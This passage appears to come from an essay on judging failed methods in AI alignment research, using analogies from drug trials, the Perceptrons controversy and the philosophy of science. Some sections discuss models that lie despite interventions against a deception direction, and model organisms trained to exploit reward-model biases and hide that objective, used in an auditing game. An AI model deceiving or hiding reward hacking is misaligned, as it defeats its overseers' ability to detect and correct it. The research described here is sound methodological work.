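Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis see these results as vindication. The early antibodies had not cleared the plaques, and when lecanemab and donanemab did, patients declined more slowly. Gantenerumab fits this account less well, because its trials failed even though it had removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab by the end. Supporters reply that it removed the amyloid too slowly.

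Critics say that half a point on an 18-point scale is too little for a patient or a family to notice, and estimates of the smallest noticeable change range from about one to two points. Some patients may also have guessed that they were not on placebo because they had swelling in the brain, which scans showed in 24% of patients on donanemab. Donanemab removed most of the amyloid, yet patients still declined at about 70% of the usual speed. If amyloid were driving the disease at that stage, removing it should have slowed the decline far more.

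The confidence intervals of the failures and the successes overlap, so the gap between them is smaller than those labels imply. All four results are consistent with a small but real benefit from clearing plaques once symptoms have begun. They are poor evidence about what starts the disease, since the damage may continue by itself after amyloid has triggered it. The critics are therefore right that the drugs do little, but those who declared amyloid refuted after solanezumab failed went too far, because brain scans already showed that the plaques were still there.

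### Three questions for an alignment method

A compound corresponds roughly to a method, and the claim about its target to the idea behind an approach. The pillars then become three questions to ask about a failed method, in this order:

1. Did the intervention take place?
2. Did it change the intermediate quantity that it was supposed to change?
3. Did the outcome follow?

Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent an intention to deceive. They subtract it while the model runs, hoping the model will lie less, but it lies as often as before. The table lists what they might find when they investigate, each with its nearest equivalent among the drugs.

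| Finding | Drug | What it mainly counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The code subtracted the direction at the wrong layer | BNC210, which patients absorbed poorly | The implementation |
| The code was right, but later layers rebuilt the signal | Solanezumab, which left the plaques in place | The method |
| The signal was gone, but the model also became worse at answering questions of every kind | Torcetrapib, which raised blood pressure | This way of removing the signal |
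| The signal was gone, nothing else changed, and the model still lied | Pelacarsen, which cut Lp(a) by 78% | The idea that this signal drives the lying |

Only the last finding is strong evidence against the idea. Answering the second question requires a manipulation check, such as Elasky and colleagues' measurement of the critic's advantage over the judge in debate.

The answer to that question is reliable only if the researchers measure the deception signal well. If they use a probe trained on the same examples they used to find the direction, the probe may miss whatever the direction missed, and they would then conclude that the signal had gone when it had only moved. A second probe, trained on different kinds of lie, would be a better check.

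### Where the comparison fails

CETP works the same way in the body today as it did in 2006, so the results of four drugs over eleven years form one body of evidence. Language models, however, change every year. Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on Chinchilla, a model that nobody would now choose to oversee. A later model might represent its own beliefs more distinctly, or hide them better. An old failure is therefore less conclusive than a failed drug trial, and an old success also becomes less informative as models change.

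Approaches also have looser boundaries than targets. CETP is one protein, and a chemist can measure whether a new molecule blocks it, but nobody can measure whether ICM belongs to the same approach as CCS. Supporters can therefore count a successful method as part of their approach and a failed one as something else. Drug developers did something similar when they changed their reason for blocking CETP from raising HDL to lowering LDL. But the companies had measured both kinds of cholesterol from the start, so anybody could see the change.

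The biggest difference is that alignment has no equivalent of human genetics. Genetic studies gave researchers evidence about HDL that did not depend on any of the four drugs. The closest substitute in alignment is to train a model to have a hidden goal and then test whether a method finds it. But the researchers choose how to train the goal in, and a goal that arose by accident might look quite different inside the model. An alignment approach therefore usually starts with less independent support than a drug target with good genetic evidence, and its supporters have less other evidence to cite when a method fails. Even genetic evidence can mislead people about what a treatment will do, as it did with pelacarsen.

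Outcomes are also harder to measure in alignment than in medicine. Heart attacks are easy to count, and a blood test shows whether Lp(a) has fallen. Nobody has a comparable test for what a model really knows, so researchers may be unable to answer the third question even when a method has worked.

Alignment researchers have a large advantage over drug developers because they can work much faster. The pelacarsen trial took seven years and involved 42 countries, while repeating a probe experiment on exactly the same model with one thing changed may take an afternoon. Pfizer often had to guess afterwards whether a drug had reached its target, but alignment researchers who have kept the code and the model can usually go back and check.

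## Extending a proven limitation too far: Minsky and Papert's Perceptrons

Examining the code and the model can show why one experiment failed, but only a proof can show that a whole class of machines will never manage a task. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved several such results about an early type of neural network. Many people then took the proofs to cover a much wider class of networks, including those with several trainable layers.

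### Rosenblatt's machine

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort pictures into classes, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s, with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first hardware version, which had a "retina" of 400 inputs, 512 association units and eight output units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 points of the retina through fixed connections. An output unit multiplied the signals from the association units by weights, added them up, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Learning changed only these weights.

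If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, Rosenblatt's procedure finds such a setting after a finite number of corrections. *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) gives the usual bound of R²/γ² corrections, where R is the length of the longest input and γ is the margin by which some setting separates the two classes. The guarantee does not apply to a task for which no correct setting exists.

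At a press event in July 1958, a simulated perceptron correctly judged whether a square was on the left or right of a field 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, though he also complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

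The task was easier than it sounded. The perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told triangles from squares of a similar size if each shape had appeared on both sides. Rosenblatt knew this, and as Olazaran points out, his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier connections and how to separate a figure from its background.

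### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single threshold unit receives the inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂, and fires when the total is greater than θ. To compute exclusive-or it has to satisfy four conditions:

- With both inputs off, it stays silent: 0 ≤ θ.
- With only the first input on, it fires: w₁ > θ.
- With only the second input on, it fires: w₂ > θ.
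- With both inputs on, it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ. The last condition requires the opposite, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long training lasts.

Adding one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit gives each input a weight of 1 and the hidden unit a weight of −2, and fires when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5.

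| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was already known in 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. He noted that networks with additional layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate units.

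### What the book proved

The machines studied in *Perceptrons* can compute exclusive-or, although people often summarise the book as a proof that perceptrons cannot. The machines had association units, and a unit that receives both inputs can do the job of the hidden unit in the table.

Minsky and Papert asked how much of the picture an association unit needs as input. They let each unit compute anything from its input, but limited the number of points it could use. A predicate is a yes-no property of the picture, and its order is the smallest limit under which some perceptron can compute it. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory", they wrote. Without a limit, one association unit could compute the whole predicate and the output unit could simply pass on the result.

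Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, restates the main theorems with modern proofs. The table gives the order of several predicates.

| Predicate | Order |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of two given points is on | 2 |
| The figure is convex | At most 3 |
| The figure is the outline of a circle | 4 |
| The number of active points is odd (parity) | All the points on the retina |
| The figure is all in one piece (connectedness) | Grows without limit as the retina grows |

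Low-order perceptrons can do some things that look difficult. For example, a perceptron can check whether a figure is convex using only association units that each take input from three points in a line and fire if the outer two belong to the figure and the middle one does not.

The proof for parity first replaces each association unit that looks at k points with simpler detectors, each of which fires when every point in some group of at most k is on. Shuffling the points doesn't change whether the number of active points is odd, so we can average the weights over all shuffles, which gives every detector of the same size the same weight. The total at the output unit then depends only on the number of active points, t, and is a polynomial in t of degree at most k. For parity, this total must be below the threshold at t = 0, above it at 1, below it at 2, and so on. With n points, it must cross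 the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

On Rosenblatt's machine, one association unit would have had to take input from all 400 points instead of 40. Even if that were possible, the weights on such detectors become impractically large. With 20 points, one weight has to be at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, for the totals for odd and even pictures to differ by at least 1.

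Minsky and Papert gave a short proof that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected if each of its association units covers only a small circle. They drew a long figure in two separate pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. Suppose the perceptron classifies a figure as connected when the total exceeds 0, and the original figure scores −1. Each change alone must then add more than 1. No unit covers both ends, so the two changes together add more than 2, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. This is the exclusive-or argument with the two ends in place of the two inputs.

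*Perceptrons* also proved that the machine still fails when the limit is on the number of points each association unit takes input from, instead of on the diameter. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, with opposite edges joined, some units would need input from many hundreds of points each.

These results were much stronger than a record of failed experiments because they also covered perceptrons nobody had built, with any training rule and any amount of data. Building a bigger machine of the same order and giving it more examples would not teach it to recognize connectedness.

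Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and are also bad at judging connectedness in complicated figures. That is a fair answer if the aim is to imitate human perception, but it doesn't weaken the theorems and is less help to an engineer. Liu describes a little robot from the book that determines whether a figure is connected by moving around the picture while remembering only two locations, so the task is easy for a machine that can work step by step.

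### The guess about more layers

Minsky and Papert wrote very little in the book about networks with several trainable layers. In the final chapter, they praise the perceptron's simplicity and its learning theorem, but say there is "no reason to suppose that any of these virtues carry over" to such networks. They give their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and add that explaining or refuting it would be worthwhile research. Olazaran quotes the passage in full and notes that they said little else on the subject.

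They could not have supported this guess by applying the earlier theorems to more layers. A machine with 400 hidden threshold units, each connected to the whole retina, can compute parity on 400 points, the earlier example. The first unit fires if at least one point is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. The output unit gives them weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. If seven points are on, seven hidden units fire and the total is 1, and if eight are on, the total is 0. A threshold of 0.5 therefore gives the right answer every time, and no weight is larger than 1.

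This network is consistent with the theorem about parity because its hidden units take input from every point, but it shows that the theorem does not stop machines with such units from computing parity. Minsky and Papert called these machines Gamba perceptrons and defined them in their introduction. In a 1971 report to their funders, they admitted that almost nothing was known about what such machines could compute, but said they believed it was little more than a low-order perceptron could. Parity is a counterexample to that belief, since a Gamba perceptron can compute it and a low-order perceptron cannot.

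A proof that the extension to multilayer networks is sterile would have had to show either that useful functions need impossibly many units or that no practical procedure can find the weights. It could not have shown that these networks are unable to represent interesting functions, since people already knew that they can represent any function with enough units. The claim about training procedures is far harder to prove than a statement about one fixed architecture, because it covers every procedure anyone might invent.

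In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit. If NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, then no training method for these networks is both fast and always successful. This doesn't make the networks useless, because the hard cases may be rare among the problems people want to solve.

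### Did the book end the research?

In the popular story, *Perceptrons* killed neural networks and their funding. Papert parodied this story in 1988 as a version of Snow White, in an essay now online at Daily Papert as *One AI or Many?*. In his version, two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, compete for the money of Lord DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to murder the natural sister. Minsky had told a similar story without irony in a 1981 New Yorker profile, saying that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons by 1969, "but our book put a stop to those".

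The dates do not fit very well with the idea that the book ended neural network research. Olazaran interviewed people from the main research groups and found that two of the groups had left the field about three years before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had repeatedly tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Around 1965 or 1966 it switched to antennas that learn to ignore interference, where a single layer worked very well. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural network machine ran out in 1966. The researchers there hired a former student of Minsky's, learned the programming language LISP, and built a robot called Shakey with money from ARPA, as DARPA was then called.

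Rosenblatt carried on, with less and less support. Marvin Denicoff of ONR told Olazaran that the office could offer about $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could fund projects with hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt never got that kind of money, and according to Denicoff he had failed to attract more well before the book came out. But at a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in July 1971, Richard O'Brien of Cornell said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a few years earlier. O'Brien blamed the drop on the Mansfield amendment, which required research funded by the Pentagon's 1970 budget to be directly relevant to a military need.

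The two accounts of the money are hard to reconcile, though O'Brien may have included grants for Rosenblatt's other work, which ranged from memory in rats to astronomy. In Olazaran's report, neither man blamed the book. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from about 1965, which hurt a project with no obvious application.

But the publication date doesn't clear Minsky and Papert entirely. Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s, and he and Papert began the book in about 1963. Researchers from the period confirmed to Olazaran that these arguments had an effect by the mid-1960s. Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute recalled that selling Shakey to ARPA took a year and a half to two years, partly because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew his group's background. Papert later admitted that he and Minsky had wanted to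 stop money and effort from being "dissipated" on such work.

The book probably mattered more afterwards, by making it harder for anyone to return to neural networks. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on them at MIT from 1967 to 1975, described Minsky and Papert as hostile and said that everybody in the field had felt the dampening effect. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for symbolic AI, the rival approach of representing knowledge as symbols and manipulating them by rules. That was poor evidence, since competitors were absent partly because few people had the money or encouragement to develop one.

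Olazaran (1996) returned to the question in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. The "official history" is the belief that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end. He attributed that belief to the rise of symbolic AI, which he thought had gained legitimacy from it. His evidence for this is good, but he goes too far in his earlier thesis when he denies that anything about Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling. The theorems are compelling for any machine that meets their conditions. People could disagree about whether parity matters and whether more layers would help, but the order of parity had been proved.

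Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, says the book "supposedly extinguished perceptron research", then recalls that neural network research died again after its revival in the 1980s and reappeared two decades later as deep learning. The second decline is roughly comparable to the first, and it happened without another *Perceptrons*. Weak results and better-funded rivals can drive researchers out of a field even without a theorem about its limits, and both were present in 1966.

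### What backpropagation answered

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train hidden units. Their networks used units whose output rises smoothly. With a threshold unit, which jumps straight from 0 to 1, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the output the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how much each weight contributed. Training then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

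Hawkins had found in 1961 that such a training method was missing, and Widrow had tried and failed to invent one. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or and other tasks that a single unit cannot learn, and Rumelhart and his colleagues correctly concluded that Minsky and Papert had been too pessimistic about multilayer machines.

They had not refuted any of the theorems, though. A network that learns parity with hidden units connected to every input is consistent with the 1969 result, which applies to networks whose units each receive only part of the picture. They also did not supply the "powerful convergence theorem" that Minsky and Papert had mentioned as a possible surprise. Backpropagation can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even when better ones exist. The evidence for it came from experiments, which were enough to show that the extension to multilayer networks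 was not sterile.

Minsky and Papert reissued the book in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. According to Liu, they felt that people had missed its lesson and that history was repeating itself. They blamed the decline of perceptron research on its own unsolved problems, above all the lack of a good way to assign credit to hidden units. They thought little of importance had changed since 1969, and they expected backpropagation to fail on large problems because it would be slow, need enormous weights and get stuck.

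Papert also complained that AI researchers had turned the book into a proof that neural nets were "universally bad", when more than half of it was about surprising things perceptrons can do. This defence is fair to the text, since Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that they were not opposed to machines that learn, and they labelled their guess as a guess. It is less convincing about their own role, given what Minsky told the New Yorker seven years before Papert's complaint.

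Minsky and Papert's new forecast has held up less well than their old theorems. Backpropagation now trains the large language models that alignment researchers study, which have many layers and billions of weights. The worry about scale was reasonable in 1988, when networks were tiny, but it was again a judgement about machines that no theorem in the book covered.

### Finding where a theorem stops

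Extending a theorem beyond the class it covers takes a new argument. To find where the theorem stops applying, we can look for the step in the proof that uses the restriction on that class and check whether the wider class still satisfies it.

| Result | Step that uses the restriction | What more layers can change |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or | The effects of the two inputs simply add up | A hidden unit can respond to the pair |
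| Low-order perceptrons cannot compute parity | No unit looks at more than k points | Hidden units can look at every point |
| Perceptrons of limited diameter cannot detect connectedness | No unit is affected by both ends of the figure | A later unit can combine signals from both ends |

The step fails in each case, so the proof goes no further. This leaves open whether multilayer networks would succeed, and the evidence in 1969 was a decade of failed attempts to train hidden units. Those failures were a decent reason to reduce the approach's funding but a poor reason to abandon it, because the attempts all lacked a workable training rule, and somebody might still find one.

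The critics of CCS distinguished their proof from their conjecture more clearly than Minsky and Papert did. They limited their theorem to the CCS loss and argued separately, with less confidence, for their doubts about the wider approach. Minsky and Papert put their guess in a few sentences near the end of a book full of theorems and did not indicate how sure they were.

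## When blaming the circumstances is legitimate

In the 1960s, someone who believed in neural networks with several trainable layers could have blamed every failed attempt on the lack of a good training rule. They would have been right, but backpropagation did not become popular until 1986. Supporters of ideas that never worked have had excuses that sounded just as good. As Duhem argued, a failed test doesn't show by itself which assumption was false, so it can't rule out any of these excuses. A researcher who blames every failure on bugs, tuning or small models can stay consistent, but she will never find out that an idea is wrong.

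### One excuse and three planets

Urbain Leverrier twice defended Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet, correctly for Uranus but not for Mercury. Alexis Bouvard had published tables predicting Uranus's positions. When the planet strayed from them, Bouvard suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Leverrier calculated where that planet would have to be and sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune the night he received the letter, in September 1846.

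In 1859 Leverrier blamed the oddities in Mercury's orbit on another unseen planet, or a group of asteroids, closer to the sun. Edmond Lescarbault, a doctor with an observatory beside his house, had seen a small object cross the sun that March and wrote to Leverrier about it. Leverrier visited him in December and announced the discovery of Vulcan on 2 January 1860. Others claimed to have seen it over the following decades, but nobody could confirm that it existed.

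Leverrier proposed an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and later proposed another, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's. The second proposal was as reasonable as the first, if anything more so, because the same kind of explanation had already succeeded once. Astronomers had to look for both planets to learn that only Neptune existed.

Astronomers also had to check that whatever they found could explain the discrepancies they had observed. Percival Lowell blamed apparent discrepancies in the orbits of the outer planets on a "Planet X", and Clyde Tombaugh's discovery of Pluto in 1930 seemed to prove him right. In 1978 the discovery of Pluto's moon Charon let astronomers estimate Pluto's mass, which was far too small to cause the discrepancies. An AI researcher makes the same kind of mistake if she finds a real bug and assumes it explains the failure, without fixing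 it and rerunning the experiment.

### Popper's rule against rescues

As a young man in Vienna, Karl Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had never seen the child but immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that he supposed it was now thousand-and-one-fold. Popper (1962) recalls the exchange in *Science*, a published lecture on his own work, and adds that Adler could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. If a theory fits every possible case, the fact that it fits another one is not evidence for it.

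Popper therefore wanted theories to rule things out. He accepted that people can always save a refuted theory by adding an ad hoc assumption, one made only for that purpose, but he thought this lowered the theory's scientific status. He also wanted scientists to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory.

Adams and Leverrier proposed Neptune to repair a failed prediction about Uranus, so a strict reading of the rule against such repairs would condemn one of astronomy's great successes. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, explains that their assumption was different because it also implied that there was a planet to be seen, with roughly a certain mass and orbit. He contrasts it with the extra circle that ancient astronomers added to the path of Mars to explain why the planet sometimes appears to move backwards, which on the usual account explained nothing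 else.

What Neptune added to the theory is surprisingly hard to define. Popper said that a good change increases a theory's content, and offered six definitions of content. Adolf Grünbaum showed that five of them fail even for Neptune. The old version of the theory implied that there were seven planets and the new one implied eight, so neither version's consequences included all of the other's. Worrall accepts this criticism but thinks Popper's idea is worth saving. People can judge an excuse without a formal measure by asking whether it implies an observation that nobody has made yet.

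### Lakatos and the missing time limit

One new prediction is not much protection, because a supporter can keep making new ones. The philosopher Imre Lakatos imagined a Newtonian physicist who learns that a planet has strayed from its predicted path. The physicist blames an unseen planet. Three years later, astronomers have a telescope big enough to look for it and find nothing, so he says a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so he says a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each excuse is testable, and finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have been a triumph. When none of them is found, he thinks of another excuse or everybody forgets the matter.

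Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, concluded that we should judge a series of theories rather than a single one. A research programme is a series of theories that share the same central claims, which supporters protect by changing the assumptions around them. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions and some come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain known results, or if the new predictions keep failing. By this standard, an alignment approach is progressive if the excuse for one failure leads to a method that does something new.

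Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that this standard has no practical force without a time limit, since a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. But any limit would be arbitrary: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

Blaming the circumstances has sometimes proved right. Copernicus's theory of 1543 implied that the nearer stars should shift slightly over the year, but nobody detected a shift until 1838. Anyone who blamed weak instruments was right, but the proof took nearly three centuries to arrive. Lakatos's own camp also misjudged a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes how Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the attempt to explain IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large rises in scores from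 one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain.

Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling people which one to work on. A scientist may stick with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as she doesn't deny its poor record. Taking a risk is rational, he wrote, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He added that journals should refuse to publish such a scientist's papers and foundations should refuse to fund her.

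Lakatos's reply did not satisfy Feyerabend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his complaint, a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them is not a police force. According to the entry, the problem is still open. Lakatos's reply seems good enough for a scientist spending her own time. It doesn't work for foundations, which he also advised, because they have to decide how poor a record is too poor to fund.

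It is hard to say when a research programme has failed, because it has no natural deadline. Judging its excuses one at a time is easier, since a specific excuse can often be checked by a definite date. Leverrier blamed the irregularities in Uranus's orbit on an undiscovered planet, and Galle found the planet on the first night he looked for it.

### Five tests of an excuse

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about an excuse for a failed method:

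1. Can somebody check it without relying on the failed result?
2. Does it predict anything new?
3. Did anyone raise it before the result came in?
4. Would it also discount the method's successes?
5. Have its supporters said what result would make them give it up?

Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis could pass the first test when an early drug failed, because brain scans showed that the plaques were still there. If a supporter's only evidence that something else went wrong is that the method didn't work, she is assuming that the method is sound.

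The timing of an excuse matters because many things in an experiment could be blamed. Suppose there are ten possible faults, and each independently has a 10% chance of looking suspicious even when it did no harm. The chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so a supporter who looks for a fault afterwards will usually find one. If the supporter had named one fault in advance, the chance of that harmless fault looking suspicious would be only 10%. Late excuses can still be true, as the one that predicted Neptune was, but they need more evidence from the other tests.

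The fourth question tests whether people apply an excuse only when it helps them. If a benchmark's answer key is unreliable, a high score on it means as little as a low one. But some excuses rightly apply only to failures. A sprained ankle gives a runner an excuse for losing and makes a win more impressive.

Leverrier's Vulcan hypothesis did well on the first two tests but badly on the last, because nobody had said how many empty searches would be enough to reject it. Astronomers still cannot rule out asteroids up to about six kilometres across inside Mercury's orbit. These would be far too small to explain Mercury's orbit, but someone who had predicted only that something was there could still be waiting for it to be found. An excuse that passes the tests is worth an experiment, but it may still be false.

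The table applies the questions to three excuses that AI researchers often make.

| Excuse | New prediction | What else it discounts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tuned it properly | The best score keeps rising as people try more settings | Wins over baselines that nobody tuned either | A long search in which the score levels off below the baseline |
| The task was the wrong one | The method wins on a kind of task named in advance | Earlier successes on the same kind of task | Losses on the tasks its supporters chose |
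| The model was too small | The method's advantage appears or grows in stronger models | Usually nothing, since a success on a weak model still counts | No improvement across several stronger models |

### "Nobody has tuned it properly"

Blaming the circumstances can be nearly right, as an old case from chemistry shows. William Prout thought that all atoms were compounds of hydrogen, so the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's came out at 35.5. According to Lakatos, Prout believed that such anomalies would disappear if chemists applied the techniques of the day carefully enough. The circumstances were to blame, but more care could not have helped, because ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which the chemical methods of the time could not separate.

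The equivalent mistake in AI is to keep adjusting settings when the fault is in something that no setting changes. To blame the settings legitimately, researchers need to name the one at fault. Kenton and colleagues blamed the early trouble with their debate training on overlong critiques. A word limit fixed the problem, and if they had been wrong, they could have found out within one more run.

Other excuses are partly right. The SAEs did worse than the linear probe at detecting harmful requests, and the lack of chats in their training data explained about half of the gap. Anyone who blames the data for the rest needs to say what else is missing from it.

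Two more cases count against blaming the circumstances. Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM, and its inventors confirmed that the settings, the obvious suspect, were right. Supervised fine-tuning did little against sycophancy even after Chen and colleagues' AI agents had tried a great many versions of it, so lack of tuning is no longer a good defence of that technique on that model.

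The same study gives some support to the excuse in general, since the agents succeeded after many attempts on behaviours where every human idea had been tried once and failed. But the agents could also switch to other ideas, so we don't know how many of the human ideas would have worked with more tuning.

### "The task was the wrong one"

Blaming the task is the hardest of the three excuses to refute, because supporters of the approach can always suggest another task. The excuse is legitimate if, before anyone tried such a task, they described the kind that would suit the approach.

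Kantamneni and colleagues named the difficult conditions in which SAE probes should help, then found no meaningful average improvement in any of them. That result largely refutes the claim that earlier probing tests were too easy. It doesn't address Sam Marks's separate claim that probing was a poor test of interpretability.

Marks also said that removing the influence of gender from a classifier would be a fair test. He volunteered that SAEs had worked well there, but that simply deleting gendered words had too, and that this had lowered his confidence. Lakatos asked for this kind of honesty about a poor record.

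The natural language autoencoders of 2026 gave his view of interpretability better support, but they do little to support SAEs, because they produce text instead of a list of features. A supporter of SAEs who cited natural language autoencoders would be defending one method with the success of another.

People who blame the circumstances for a failure also have to discount successes in the same circumstances. If probing is the wrong task for SAEs, the slight advantage that Anthropic once found for SAE probes is not evidence for SAEs. If stories are the wrong material for debate, supporters cannot cite the later experiments in which debate helped judges answer questions about the same stories.

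In 2026, Kenton and colleagues suggested that the critic in the Wells experiment went wrong because the mathematics problems were too easy for the model. This excuse has not yet been tested. It would be ruled out if the critic still won with spurious objections on harder problems.

### "The model was too small"

A method that depends on a model's abilities may fail one year and work the next, because AI models regularly learn to do things that earlier ones could not. This has been confirmed for debate. Researchers blamed a null result in 2023 on GPT-4's poor debating, and judges did benefit from a stronger debater the next year. In most sciences it would be strange to blame a failure on circumstances like these, because the object of study does not improve. Mercury, for example, did not change between 1859 and 1915 in a way that made its orbit easier to explain.

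Another example is the probe that Canavan and colleagues trained to compare numbers. It identified malicious commands much better on a model with 70 billion parameters than on one with 8 billion, so a team that had tried only the smaller model would have been right to blame its size for the weaker results.

A bigger or stronger model won't always fix a method that failed. Debate hardly helped the gpt-oss judge, apparently because the judge rarely checked the critic's objections, and a bigger debater would not obviously change that. Nick Cammarata made an old image-recognition network far easier to interpret without enlarging it, so anyone who had blamed its size would have enlarged it unnecessarily. Greater strength can also make a method work less well, as it did in the oversight games that Engels and others studied.

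"Too small" needs a more exact meaning before anyone can test it. The supporter should say which model has to be stronger, the one doing the work or the one checking it, and what it must be able to do. The critics of CCS thought Chinchilla might have been too weak for their experiment on political stances. That excuse would pass the tests if it were narrowed to the claim that Chinchilla could not tell from a few statements which political group a speaker belonged to. Researchers could check that directly by prompting it to name the group.

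The excuse is also unusually easy to test. Copernicus's followers had to wait for better telescopes, but a researcher today can often run the same code on several existing models of different sizes within days. A supporter who has had the time and money to do this but has not run the test deserves less patience than one waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet.

We can also use new models to answer Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer. Suppose a method has failed, and we think there is a 50% chance that the only reason is that models are too weak. Otherwise, it will never work. If the excuse of weak models is right, each new generation has some fixed chance of being the first strong enough. The table shows how likely the excuse still is after people have tried the method on several generations and it has failed each time.

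| Generations tried without success | If each had a 30% chance | If each had a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 47% |
| 3 | 26% | 42% |
| 5 | 14% | 37% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |

Feyerabend was right that there is no moment when waiting suddenly becomes irrational, but each failure lowers the chance that waiting longer will succeed. The table also shows how people can cheat. Someone who expected success within a generation or two might claim, after five failures, that she never gave any single generation more than a 10% chance. She has then moved from 14% to 37% without any new evidence. She can't do that if she wrote down her estimate for each generation before the first attempt.

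## Designing experiments whose failure is informative

Most of what makes a failure informative, including written estimates, has to be in place before the experiment starts. A researcher who leaves out a comparison has to either guess what it would have shown or run the experiment again.

### The aim: a test that a sound idea would pass

Mayo's idea of a severe test states the aim well. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she writes that a claim is severely tested if it passes a test "that probably would have found flaws, were they present". People mostly use this standard to judge successes, but it applies equally to the conclusion that the approach behind a failed method is unsound. That conclusion has passed a severe test if the method would very probably have succeeded had the approach been sound.

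In an informative experiment, a sound idea should be unlikely to fail and an unsound one unlikely to succeed. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) covers both requirements by describing a good test as one that probably finds evidence that a hypothesis is false "just if it is".

Suppose an unsound idea has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. Failure is then 18 times as likely for an unsound idea as for a sound one if the sound idea would succeed 95% of the time (0.90 / 0.05), but only 1.8 times as likely if it would succeed half the time (0.90 / 0.50). Making the task easier raises a sound idea's chances, but past some point unsound ideas will start to pass too.

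### Planting a flaw on purpose

These chances are hard to estimate for a method that looks for hidden flaws, because nobody knows which flaws an ordinary model has. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and test whether the method finds it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others ran an auditing game with one of these models. They had trained it to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later released a replication for other researchers to use.

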